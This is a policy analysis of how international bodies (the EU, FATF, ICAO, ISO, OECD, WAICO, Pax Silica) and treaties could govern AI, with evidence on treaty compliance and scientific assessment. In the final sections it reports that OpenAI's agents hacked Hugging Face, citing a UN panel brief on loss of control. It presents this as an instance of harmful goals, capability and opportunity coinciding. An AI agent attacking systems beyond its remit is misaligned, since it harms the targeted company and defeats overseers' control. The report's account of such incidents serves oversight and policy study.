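The EU demands much more of applicants. A candidate needs democratic institutions and a working market economy, and it must adopt the whole body of EU law, which negotiators divide into 35 chapters. Every existing member has to agree before a chapter opens or closes. The prospect of membership has led governments to change sensitive laws. Türkiye, for example, abolished the death penalty while it was trying to start membership talks.

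But candidates have to believe they will get the reward. North Macedonia changed its name in 2019 to end a dispute with Greece that had blocked its path to the EU and NATO. France then blocked the start of EU talks, and Bulgaria did the same the next year.

Once a country has joined, the EU can no longer influence it with the promise of membership, so it relies on courts and money. In December 2022 EU governments froze about €6.3 billion of funding for Hungary over corruption and the rule of law. In June 2024 the EU's top court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million for each further day it broke asylum rules. States accept such powers because the single market is worth so much to them, and they can still leave, as Britain did in 2020.

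A large market also gives the EU leverage over foreign companies. Its AI Act applies to developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever the developers are based. Macron's proposal to tie market access to the Paris principles would use the same leverage. But companies can respond by withholding products, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept a model that handles images as well as text out of the EU, blaming the unpredictability of European regulation.

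### Rules that banks and airlines help to enforce

The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it later took on terrorist financing. It has no founding treaty, and its standards, the 40 Recommendations, are not legally binding. It has 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to the standards, most of them through regional bodies.

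The FATF checks compliance through "mutual evaluation". Experts from other countries read a country's laws, then visit to question officials, police and banks. They grade its compliance with each Recommendation. They separately grade how well its system achieves 11 practical outcomes, such as confiscating criminals' money, because a country can pass good laws and never use them.

A country with bad enough results usually gets a year to improve. If it does too little, the FATF agrees an action plan with the government and adds the country to its public "grey list". The country can leave the list after it completes the plan and the FATF visits to confirm the changes. The FATF puts the worst cases on a "black list", which at the end of 2025 consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. The FATF asks all countries to apply extra checks to business with these three, and to take further countermeasures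 against North Korea and Iran.

Some banks charge more to customers whose money comes from a country on the FATF's grey list, or drop them, because regulators expect banks to consider where money comes from and the extra checks cost money. The FATF does not ask anyone to cut off these countries.

In *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) used records of messages between banks and found that listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change. In the IMF working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) studied 89 emerging and developing countries and estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

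The second estimate is surprisingly large. Countries often enter the list when they are already in trouble, so investors might have left anyway. Kida and Paetzold used machine learning to choose which economic conditions to control for, but this method can't account for problems missing from their data.

The lists also seem to change laws and sometimes behaviour. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) found that listed countries were quicker to criminalise terrorist financing in line with the FATF's standards. While Pakistan was on the grey list, from 2018 to 2022, its courts convicted Hafiz Saeed of financing terrorism. India and the United States blame him for the 2008 Mumbai attacks. It is much harder to tell whether the lists have reduced money laundering, because nobody knows how much of it there is.

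The FATF has been easier on the United States, its most powerful member. In 2016 it gave the country the lowest grade for transparency about who owns companies, but did not grey-list it. The FATF raised the grade in 2024, after a new law required companies to report their owners. A year later, the US Treasury exempted American companies from that requirement. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies. Firms in tax havens followed the identification rules more often than firms in rich OECD countries, including the United States.

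The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, does have a treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) notes that formal treaty commitments were easier to get then than now. Even so, the convention lets states opt out of most of ICAO's technical standards. ICAO's Council adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote, and a state that will not follow it must notify ICAO of the difference. The rules for flying over the high seas are an exception and apply to everyone.

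States rarely want to opt out of much, because other states can refuse to recognise aircraft certificates and pilot licences that fall below ICAO's minimum standards. ICAO has more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, covering subjects as specific as runway markings. It also audits whether each government has the laws, inspectors and procedures to supervise its airlines. The results were once confidential, but ICAO now publishes a score for each state and warns the public about serious unresolved problems.

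The United States adds a commercial penalty. Since 1992 its Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed for itself whether foreign governments supervise airlines to ICAO standards. If a government fails, its airlines may keep their existing US flights but can't add new ones. Mexico faced this restriction from May 2021 to September 2023, and Thailand from 2015 to 2025. US airlines could still add flights to Mexico during that time, so the penalty also helped American companies. An AI body that certified countries, as Trager and colleagues propose, would work similarly.

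But a good audit score can be misleading. The United States scored highly, yet the FAA had approved the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had left much of the certification work to Boeing. After the second crash, China and many other countries grounded the aircraft before the United States did. Countries that relied on each other's approvals of AI models would also need to be able to withdraw recognition quickly, even from the country with the most expertise.

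### ISO and the OECD

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a network of national standards bodies. In 2017 it and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set up a joint committee on AI. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), sets out how an organisation should manage AI, including how it assigns responsibility and assesses risks. Companies can pay an outside auditor to certify that they follow it, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. A certificate gives customers some evidence of how a company is run, but it does not show that any particular model is safe.

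Other laws can give these voluntary standards more force. Under a WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade, members must normally base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. A voluntary standard can therefore limit what a government may later require. The agreement covers goods, so it is uncertain how far it applies to AI sold as an online service. Companies and governments still have a strong reason to place their own experts on the standards committees, and the rich ones can afford to send more.

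The OECD, which has 38 mostly wealthy member countries, adopted its AI Principles in 2019. They call for AI to be transparent, secure and accountable, among other things, but leave governments to decide what this means in practice. Their language has spread well beyond the OECD. The G20, which includes China, Russia and India, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's a month later, and the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty define AI in similar terms to the OECD. The OECD also publishes developers' reports on how they follow the G7's voluntary code of conduct, but does not check whether the reports are true.

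The OECD can be much tougher when governments let it. It monitors a binding treaty against bribing foreign officials. Reviewers assess each country, and the other members can approve the report on a country even if that country objects. An essay in IPS Journal by a former OECD chief of staff recommends this system as a model for AI.

### China's new organisation

China argues that the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is needed because existing bodies neglect what developing countries need. At WAICO's launch, President Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to "the call of the Global South", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also criticised restrictions on advanced chip exports, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (2026). RCC reports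 that WAICO's listed functions are harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI.

China proposed WAICO in July 2025. A year later, 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, including Russia, Brazil, ten African states and twelve Asian states (The Straits Times, *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*). Several more states, including Vietnam and Iran, signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November WAICO had 38 founding members, and that month China became the first to approve the agreement (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month, but WAICO was still preparing to become fully operational.

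*China Plants The Flag* (AI Central, 2026) notes that no major Western democracy joined WAICO. It also cites a study that compared WAICO with 15 other bodies involved in AI governance and found that none of the eight Western or like-minded bodies put development first. At the conference where WAICO was launched, China offered developing countries 5,000 places for AI training and research over five years. *When the South Writes Its Own AI Rules* (Xiong, 2026), a sympathetic account, argues that countries without frontier models have to build up their own AI industries before they can worry about governing them.

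Critics see WAICO as a bid for influence. Expansión's *WAICO* (2026) places the organisation among several Chinese-backed bodies that put state sovereignty first, which leaves less room for international pressure on governments that violate human rights. The article also warns that finance without political conditions can create new kinds of dependence, and that rival bodies could adopt incompatible safety standards. It accepts that including more countries could improve AI governance. None of WAICO's listed functions would involve inspecting China's developers, so joining restricts China very little.

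### American exports and supply chains

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 as a partnership to secure the supplies AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries signed the first declaration. The State Department calls it "a positive-sum partnership" that is not meant to isolate others (LatestLY's *US Forms Pax Silica with Allies* (2025)). The United Arab Emirates and the Netherlands attended the launch without signing, according to KBS World's *Pax Silica*, but both had joined by June 2026. That month, 35 countries signed a declaration on the opportunities of AI. At the event, US Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said that governments should not approach AI mainly through restriction, and announced faster customs processing for partners that ship AI goods through Panama (The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*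 (2026)).

Ten countries signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration, on 15 November 2026. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints it. The signatories agree that protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure is "a shared endeavor", and plan working groups on security, resilience and other subjects. The declaration sets no safety test for models and no penalty for a country that ignores it.

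A separate US programme promotes exports of American AI. Companies form groups that offer foreign customers a package of chips, data tools, models, security and applications. In November 2026 the Commerce Department selected 33 of these groups, led by 19 companies. They will get government help with marketing but no guaranteed contracts, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*. The programme also gives priority to their export licence applications and helps them find federal finance.

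David Fogel, the official in charge, told Congress that "this is a race America has to win" (IANS, *US steps up AI, minerals race against China*). That sounds much less like a positive-sum partnership, and it supports critics who think the American programmes mainly serve American interests. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, worry instead that the government could simply approve deals that companies would have made anyway, and they urge it to use the programme as a tool of foreign policy.

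Partnership does not protect a country from American restrictions. The day after Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, the United States announced a rule extending its licence requirements for advanced chips to five more countries. IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* lists them as Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil. Countries also do not necessarily have to choose between the United States and China, since Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO.

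### The four questions for voluntary bodies

| Body or programme | May a state stay out? | Are members bound? | Does anyone check? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO | Yes, at the cost of guaranteed trade terms | Yes, until they leave | Yes: other members complain and panels rule | Retaliation by the injured member, though a loser can block a ruling by appealing |
| EU | Yes, at the cost of full membership of the single market | Yes, until they leave | Yes: the Commission and the courts | Fines and frozen funding |
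| FATF | Yes, but it can still list them | Not in law | Yes: mutual evaluation | Public listing, then loss of business |
| ICAO | Yes | Yes, but they may opt out of most technical standards by notice | Yes: audits, with published scores | Public warnings; other states may restrict airlines |
| ISO standards | Yes | No, unless a law or contract adopts them | Auditors, if a company seeks a certificate | Loss of the certificate |
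| OECD AI Principles | Yes | No | Discussion and reports | No set penalty |
| WAICO | Yes | By its founding agreement, though its listed functions are cooperative | Inspection is not a listed function | Punishment is not a listed function |
| Pax Silica and US AI exports | Yes | Not by the declarations; US export law binds separately | US officials review export packages and licence applications | A partner may lose US support or supplies |

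### Speed, reach and the limits of market pressure

Bodies without binding rules can move fast. The FATF issued its first 40 Recommendations within a year of its creation, and it adopted rules on terrorist financing less than two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The IAEA's Additional Protocol, by contrast, took six years to agree. Quick agreements can also be short-lived. The IPS Journal essay praises the speed with which governments created the FATF, but notes that the OECD's 2021 deal on a minimum corporate tax unravelled when President Trump withdrew the United States in 2025.

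The FATF can also affect countries that never agreed to its rules, because banks can charge customers from those countries more. Similar pressure could influence AI developers in countries that refuse to join an agreement, if those developers want foreign customers, investment or chips.

Market pressure works only on those with enough to lose. North Korea and Iran have been on the FATF's black list for years, but sanctions had already cut them off from most international banking. The same applies to companies. Suppose a developer earns $400 million a year in countries that require a safety test costing $100 million. It will probably take the test. But if those countries told it to abandon a model it expected to earn $5 billion, the threat of losing $400 million would not be enough. Market pressure would not work at all on a military laboratory that sells nothing.

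Voluntary rules also tend to match what members already do. In October 2023 the G7's code of conduct called for outside testing, protection of model weights and ways to identify AI-generated content. Leading American companies had promised the White House much the same that July. Writing such promises down is useful because it puts pressure on slower companies, but it changes little at the companies that made them first.

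The WTO could demand more of China because China applied late and the existing members could make it wait. An AI body would not have this advantage over the United States and China, which have the most advanced developers, if they were founding members. They would help write the entry terms, and neither would have much reason to agree to terms its own companies did not already meet.

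## Whether compulsory duties change what states do

A state can comply fully with a binding treaty without changing its behavior, if it would have acted the same way with no treaty. It can also sign a treaty and ignore it. To learn whether a duty had any effect, researchers have to estimate what the state would have done without the duty, which nobody can observe.

### The evidence from other treaties

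*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest attempt to measure the effects of treaties. Hoffman, who led the work, described it for the campaign group Democracy Without Borders. Over ten years, his team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effect. The team then pooled the 82 better studies, which contained 199 estimates covering 53 treaties.

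These studies measured very different outcomes, from trade to child labour, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). If one treaty appears to cut child labour by 4 percentage points with a standard error of 2 points, and another appears to raise trade by 30% with a standard error of 15 points, Z is 2 in both cases. A high Z means that an effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but the effect may still be small, because a small effect measured precisely can have a higher Z than a large one measured imprecisely.

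*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a brief for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that treaties on trade and finance consistently did what governments intended, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security mostly had no measurable effect. The studies it draws on linked the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's forerunner, to less child labour and the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and then face little penalty for breaking them.

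For the five fields where treaties did badly, the team also compared four design features. Treaties with enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, did better than those without. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. The team's published protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, lists the enforcement comparison as planned, so the result is unlikely to be a chance pattern found after trying dozens of others. But governments may add penalties to treaties on subjects where they already want results, and then their commitment, rather than the penalties, would explain why those treaties did better.

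The result on oversight seems to weaken the case for an AI inspectorate, because inspection is a kind of oversight, but it may not carry over. Oversight of a human rights treaty often consists of a committee reading reports that governments write about themselves, whereas an inspector can visit a site and take samples.

The review by Hoffman's team also found the largest effects when researchers measured from signing, much smaller effects from ratification, and no effects from entry into force, which is when the legal duty begins. One possible explanation is that negotiating and signing change governments' attitudes and the law itself adds nothing. Another is that governments change their laws early so that they can comply from the first day, in which case the coming duty caused the change before it took effect. The review cannot distinguish between these explanations.

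Poirier and Hoffman also report that treaties from economic bodies such as the OECD and WTO had measurable effects, while those from UN agencies did not, and that effects seemed to shrink as more countries joined the negotiations. They suggest that satisfying more governments requires a weaker text. These findings count against negotiating a demanding AI treaty among all 193 UN members, although a smaller group would leave more states outside the treaty.

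### Why security treaties are hard to judge

Mathieu Poirier's answer of "Not really" in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* is too sweeping for security treaties. He and Hoffman acknowledge in their brief that researchers have not studied many treaties rigorously enough to show a benefit. The review also covered only treaties among three or more countries, so it left out the nuclear arms agreements between Washington and Moscow. An AI agreement between the United States and China would probably be more like those agreements than like the Convention on the Rights of the Child.

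The effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is hard to measure. Governments hide weapons programmes, so researchers disagree about which states had one and when it ended. Because very few states have built a bomb, reclassifying a handful of events can reverse a study's findings, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank. Its *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* still concludes that the treaty has probably held proliferation back, making it "harder to do and easier to stop", though nobody can say with confidence by how much. An AI treaty meant to prevent a rare catastrophe would be at least as hard to evaluate, because ten years without one could mean either that the treaty worked or that the danger was never there.

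Errors can also make treaties look more effective than they are. If human rights slowly improve in most countries while more countries ratify a treaty, the two trends will move together even if neither affects the other. Chilton and Posner (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, warn that researchers who ignore such long-term trends may credit treaties with improvements they did not cause.

### Help or punishment

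Lawyers and political scientists have argued since the 1990s about why states keep treaties. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that states generally mean to comply, and they acknowledge that this is an assumption. Lawyers often repeat Louis Henkin's remark that almost all nations obey almost all international law almost all of the time, but Chayes and Chayes knew of nobody who had supplied evidence for it, and they doubted that anyone could. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but never invaded Turkey, Jordan or Saudi Arabia, and it is unclear how many years of respecting those three borders would offset the two invasions.

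There are reasons to expect states to comply with treaties. Governments have limited time, so officials follow an established rule instead of repeatedly working out whether it still serves their interests. Inside a ministry, anyone who proposes openly breaking a treaty has a lot of persuading to do. States also help write the treaties they join, and by the time a country signs, most of the people who could undermine the agreement have been consulted. Before the talks on protecting the ozone layer, for example, the US State Department had to clear its position with the Commerce and Energy Departments, the Environmental Protection Agency, NASA and several other offices.

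Chayes and Chayes argue that most breaches happen because a rule is unclear, a government lacks money or skill, or circumstances have changed. Their remedies are clearer rules, technical help, openness and a good way of settling disputes. They consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use. They also think a treaty needs only an "acceptable" level of compliance. That is reasonable for many treaties. A fishing agreement, for example, can survive some cheating. It is much less reassuring if a single breach could release a model that causes mass casualties.

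Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that states usually comply but dispute what Chayes and Chayes infer from it. In their analogy, school orchestras that lose most of their rehearsals make no more mistakes at concerts because they switch to easier music. A school board member who only counts wrong notes mistakenly concludes that rehearsals are useless. Governments similarly choose their treaties, and few will spend years negotiating one that they expect members to break.

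A treaty can have high compliance and still change little. Suppose ten countries each have 100 AI data centres, and without a treaty each would protect 48 of them properly against theft. If a treaty requires each country to protect 50 and all ten comply, it adds 20 protected centres. If a tougher treaty requires 88, and six countries comply while four do nothing extra, it adds 240. The G7's code of conduct for AI developers could also have high compliance without changing much, because leading companies had already promised most of what it contains.

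Downs and colleagues call the gap between what a treaty requires and what states would have done anyway its "depth". They argue that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement, and that famous agreements with little enforcement were often shallow. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic weapons, in 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers at existing levels but let both sides add missiles on submarines. The second, in 1979, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50–70%. Most of the early cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before the Montreal Protocol was ratified.

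In trade, by contrast, governments strengthened enforcement when they agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers. Under GATT, the losing country could block a ruling against it, and members authorised retaliation only once. Governments created the WTO alongside the deeper cuts and made its penalties nearly automatic. Downs and colleagues doubt that states would have accepted those cuts without stronger enforcement.

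They also use a simple model to show how quickly the punishment needed to prevent cheating grows as tariff cuts deepen. Two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and the only punishment for cheating is that the other side abandons the deal for a time. A deal to cut tariffs by 5% needs a punishment lasting two periods. Even the threat of abandoning the deal forever can sustain a cut of only about 37%. Deeper cuts need more punishment because they increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the benefit of the deal. That reason applies generally, although the exact figures depend on invented assumptions.

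Other breaches would have happened even with better drafting. The Washington Naval Treaty limited the size of warships from 1923. It allowed converted aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the American *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were closer to 36,000. A Japanese cruiser and an Italian one were each about 20% bigger than their governments had announced, which unclear wording cannot explain.

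Downs and colleagues admit that some cases fit their theory badly. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Washington and Moscow agreed to eliminate a class of missiles and then to cut strategic warheads by about 40%, with no provision for punishing violations. The Soviet system was collapsing at the time, so the cuts may have been less of a sacrifice than they looked, but Downs and colleagues leave that question open.

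Selection does not explain every treaty effect either. The political scientist Beth Simmons found that countries which formally promised the IMF not to restrict payments for imports mostly kept the promise. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that the countries willing to promise were already likely to comply. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared countries that had been similar beforehand and still found a substantial effect, according to a summary by PoliSciData. The treaty concerned finance, the field in which Hoffman and colleagues also found that treaties work.

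### When a breach pays

Downs and colleagues say that a punishment must cost the violator at least as much as it gains. If the violator might escape detection, a state that weighs only these costs keeps the rule when

*p × s > g*

where *g* is the gain from a breach, *p* is the chance of detection and *s* is the loss if caught. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 40, the chance of detection has to be above 0.25. If the loss halves to 20, it has to be above 0.5. The numbers in the table are invented.

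| Case | Gain (*g*) | Loss if caught (*s*) | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 40 | Above 0.25 |
| The penalty halves | 10 | 20 | Above 0.5 |
| The penalty is smaller than the gain | 10 | 8 | Even certain detection is too little |
| A damaged reputation adds 10 to the loss | 10 | 50 | Above 0.2 |
| Fear of a cheating rival adds 15 to the gain | 25 | 40 | Above 0.625 |

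The third row may help explain why Hoffman and colleagues found no benefit from oversight alone. Inspectors raise *p*, but a higher *p* makes no difference if little happens to the states they catch.

Chayes and Chayes point out that discovery can remove the gain from a breach. Suppose that a secret project costs 3 to set up and would be worth 10, but only if rivals do not find out in time to respond. If the chance that they find out in time is 0.8, the project's expected value is 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is less than the set-up cost of 3. Inspection then deters cheating without any penalty. Whether this applies to AI depends on timing. Rivals who learn of a dangerous training run in its first week may be able to respond, but if they learn of it after the developer has a finished model and several copies, the developer keeps most of the gain.

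The formula leaves out a lot. Reputation usually adds to *s*, because a state known to have broken one agreement finds it harder to make another, but a government that expects to lose office soon may not care about that. The formula also treats the state as a single actor, but a defence ministry may gain from a breach that would embarrass the foreign ministry, and the outcome depends on which ministry prevails.

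Fear that a rival is cheating is probably the most important omission for AI. In the last row, a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is already cheating, and that it would lose 30 by obeying the rule while the rival cheats. Breaking the rule avoids an expected loss of 15, which raises *g* from 10 to 25. Such a government may cheat even though it would prefer that everyone complied. Inspections of the rival would reduce that fear, so they can benefit the government even if they never find a violation.

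The formula also leaves out states that never joined, which have no duty to breach. Other countries can only put pressure on them, as the FATF does with its lists.

States can also comply with a rule without achieving its purpose. Chayes and Chayes mention that members of the international whaling convention stayed within their quotas, but whale numbers crashed because the quotas were too high. Full compliance with a badly chosen threshold for AI training could fail in the same way.

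### Lessons from dual-use agreements

Wasil and colleagues drew lessons for AI from five security arrangements for dual-use technology: the nuclear, chemical and biological regimes, the START treaties between Washington and Moscow, and the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports. They recommend strong verification, governing boards that reflect both geography and technical strength, and inspections that protect legitimate secrets. They also recommend agreements that can adapt to new technology and give members some benefit for joining. On enforcement, they mainly observe that these bodies have to rely on others.

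A dispute over an unrelated issue can end inspections that were working. Under the first START treaty, each side kept inspectors around the clock at certain sites in the other country, where they checked every vehicle big enough to hide a banned item. Both sides also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. The later New START treaty relied on periodic visits and exchanges of data. Russia stopped inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads, but neither could check the other's compliance as well as before.

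The Wassenaar Arrangement has survived but become less useful. Its members update their lists of controlled goods by consensus. After invading Ukraine, Russia obstructed updates, so other members agreed on new controls among themselves. They cannot expel Russia because the arrangement has no procedure for it. If an AI body needed every member's consent to revise a technical threshold, any member could obstruct revisions in the same way.

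Five cases cannot establish how much verification contributes, especially as the weapons treaty without inspectors also covers the weapons that are easiest to hide. Still, the lesson on verification is consistent with Hoffman and colleagues' finding if detection and punishment are considered separately, because penalties are useless without evidence of a breach and may be needed for that evidence to have any effect.

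These lessons apply less clearly to a technology that private companies lead. Governments own nuclear missiles, so an agreement to limit missiles binds the party that controls them. An AI treaty has to give both companies and their governments a reason to comply. Suppose a company would gain $500 million by skipping a safety test, and its government fines offenders $1 billion and catches 60% of them. The expected fine is $600 million, so the company runs the test. But the government also has to want to collect the fine. If it fears that punishing its best company would let a foreign rival take the market, and other states will do nothing about its leniency, it has a strong incentive not to enforce the law. An AI treaty would therefore need consequences for governments that fail to enforce their own laws, as well as for those that cheat directly.

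A company might also break the rules without its government knowing. Chayes and Chayes's remedies fit that case well, because a regulator with too few experts needs training and staff, and sanctions would only make it poorer.

Synthetic DNA is a closer comparison to AI than missiles are. Most of the companies that make it are private, and their products are useful in medicine but could help someone build a pathogen. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026) argues for a binding duty on all states to make these companies screen orders, because people trying to avoid screening could otherwise turn to an unregulated supplier in another country. The paper finds a legal basis for this duty in the Biological Weapons Convention and in Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state groups. But states would have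 to clarify that their existing duties include screening, and according to the paper, agreement on that is likely to be difficult. Similarly, a broad duty to prevent harm from AI could easily be in force for years before governments agree that it requires any particular test.

Private control of AI makes some of the other lessons harder to follow. Wasil and colleagues want an AI body to have strong technical staff, and suggest that talented people may prefer an organisation with a constructive mission to one that only polices. The body would have to recruit these people from companies that can pay far more. Sharing benefits would also be harder, because a government that promises other countries access to advanced AI would have to buy that access or force a company to provide it.

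Private companies may in one respect be easier to watch than a secret weapons programme. They have investors, customers and suppliers, and their staff often move to competitors, so many people might notice a breach and report it. This advantage would largely disappear if a government moved the work into a classified military project.

### Where compulsion adds something

A binding duty probably adds little when states would do the same thing anyway, or when they want to do it but lack the means. Compulsion is more likely to matter when a rule is burdensome to follow and other states can detect a breach and punish it enough to outweigh the gain. Trade rules come closest to meeting these conditions, because a banned tariff is hard to hide and the injured country can raise its own tariffs in response. But exporters also lobby their governments to keep trade agreements, so punishment can't explain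 all of the good results for trade treaties.

There is better evidence that consequences change what states do than that legally binding duties do. States can face consequences under standards with little legal force, as with the FATF, and the Biological Weapons Convention is binding but has few consequences for violations. But binding duties can make consequences easier to apply, because they can give inspectors a right to enter and let other states retaliate lawfully.

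No outside body could impose a loss on the United States or China large enough to outweigh a major military advantage. Each country would have to deter the other, as in nuclear arms control, where a side that cheated could expect the other to stop disarming. This deterrence works only if each country can discover the other's breach in time to catch up.

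## Scientific assessment and the reporting of incidents

States can respond to a dangerous AI project in another country only if they find out about it in time, and they now depend heavily on what AI companies choose to publish. Proposals for an AI body often merge two ways of informing governments. The first is scientific assessment, in which experts gather evidence about AI's capabilities and dangers and judge how strong that evidence is. The second is a duty to report incidents, which requires a company or state that knows about a failure to disclose it. Experts can assess published research without anyone's permission, but a reporting duty applies to people who may prefer to keep quiet.

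### Two scientific assessments

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. According to Fudan University, the Panel turns scattered research into a shared factual basis, while governments discuss policy in a separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* reports that the UN chose the Panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. The members serve in a personal capacity. The General Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

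The Panel's preliminary report, published in July 2026, found that the world has no assurance that anyone can prevent AI from causing harm, and that many countries cannot evaluate the most advanced systems for themselves. It also found that the United States has 75% of the computing power of the top 500 AI supercomputers, and China 15%. Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the Panel with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that it had included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This makes the report harder to dismiss, but it may also leave out the newest dangers, because scientists are least likely to agree about them.

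The Panel can also respond to events. On 21 September it published a brief on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Researchers had warned that humans could lose control of an AI system if it had a harmful goal, the ability to pursue that goal and an environment that let it do so. Bengio said all three had now occurred together in a real system (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). The brief did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was, and it offered governments options instead of recommendations.

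The International AI Safety Report is older and has a narrower subject, the risks of general-purpose AI. Britain commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the EU. Bengio leads this report too and has full editorial control. Government representatives on an advisory panel can comment and dissent. Ireland's representative, for example, objected that the 2024 interim version was too negative. The first full report appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two short updates in between because the field was changing quickly.

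Neither project imposes a duty on anyone, and this has advantages. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, has 195 governments approve its summaries line by line, which makes the conclusions hard for them to disown later. But the process usually takes five to seven years (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, 2024), and critics have accused the IPCC of softening its predictions to reach agreement. An AI assessment that took that long would describe models no longer in use. The AI Panel also started work despite American opposition, which a treaty body with powers over American companies could not have done.

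Pouget and colleagues recommended a broad UN report that governments would help write and a faster report on advanced AI by independent scientists. The UN chose independent scientists for its Panel as well, so both reports are now relatively quick, but neither has the political backing that line-by-line government approval gives the IPCC.

The main objection to voluntary assessment is that scientists with no right to information see only what companies let them see. The International AI Safety Report began with no way to use secret or proprietary data. The September brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and on an investigation by the research group METR. The brief traces the agents' misbehaviour back to May. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report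 on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked METR and another group, Redwood Research, to examine only 7 to 13 July. Outsiders have to rely largely on the company's own account of the earlier weeks.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres responded to the brief by encouraging experts from AI companies to engage with the Panel, but they can decline (dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*). Giving the Panel power to demand documents would supply the missing evidence, but it would need new law, and companies might treat the scientists as investigators. A separate duty to report incidents could supply much of that evidence without changing the Panel.

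### Nuclear accidents, epidemics and air crashes

States can bring a binding treaty into force quickly when a disaster has just happened and the treaty imposes only a modest duty. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which entered into force the following month.

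The convention requires a state to notify others "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, if an accident could send a significant amount of radiation across its border. It doesn't set a deadline in hours or a penalty for failing to notify. States don't have to report accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five recognised nuclear powers said they would do so voluntarily.

The duty to report nuclear accidents has had few serious tests. Japan informed the IAEA about Fukushima on the day of the earthquake in March 2011. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals, most likely to the Mayak nuclear complex. Russia denied that an accident had happened there. It could also argue that it had no duty to notify anyone, because the levels in other countries were too low to be dangerous.

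The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 parties, give a government 48 hours to assess a worrying outbreak after its national authorities hear of it. If the outbreak might be an international emergency, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of that assessment. The WHO can also ask a government to confirm unofficial reports, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours. States agreed to these rules in 2005, after China concealed the spread of SARS.

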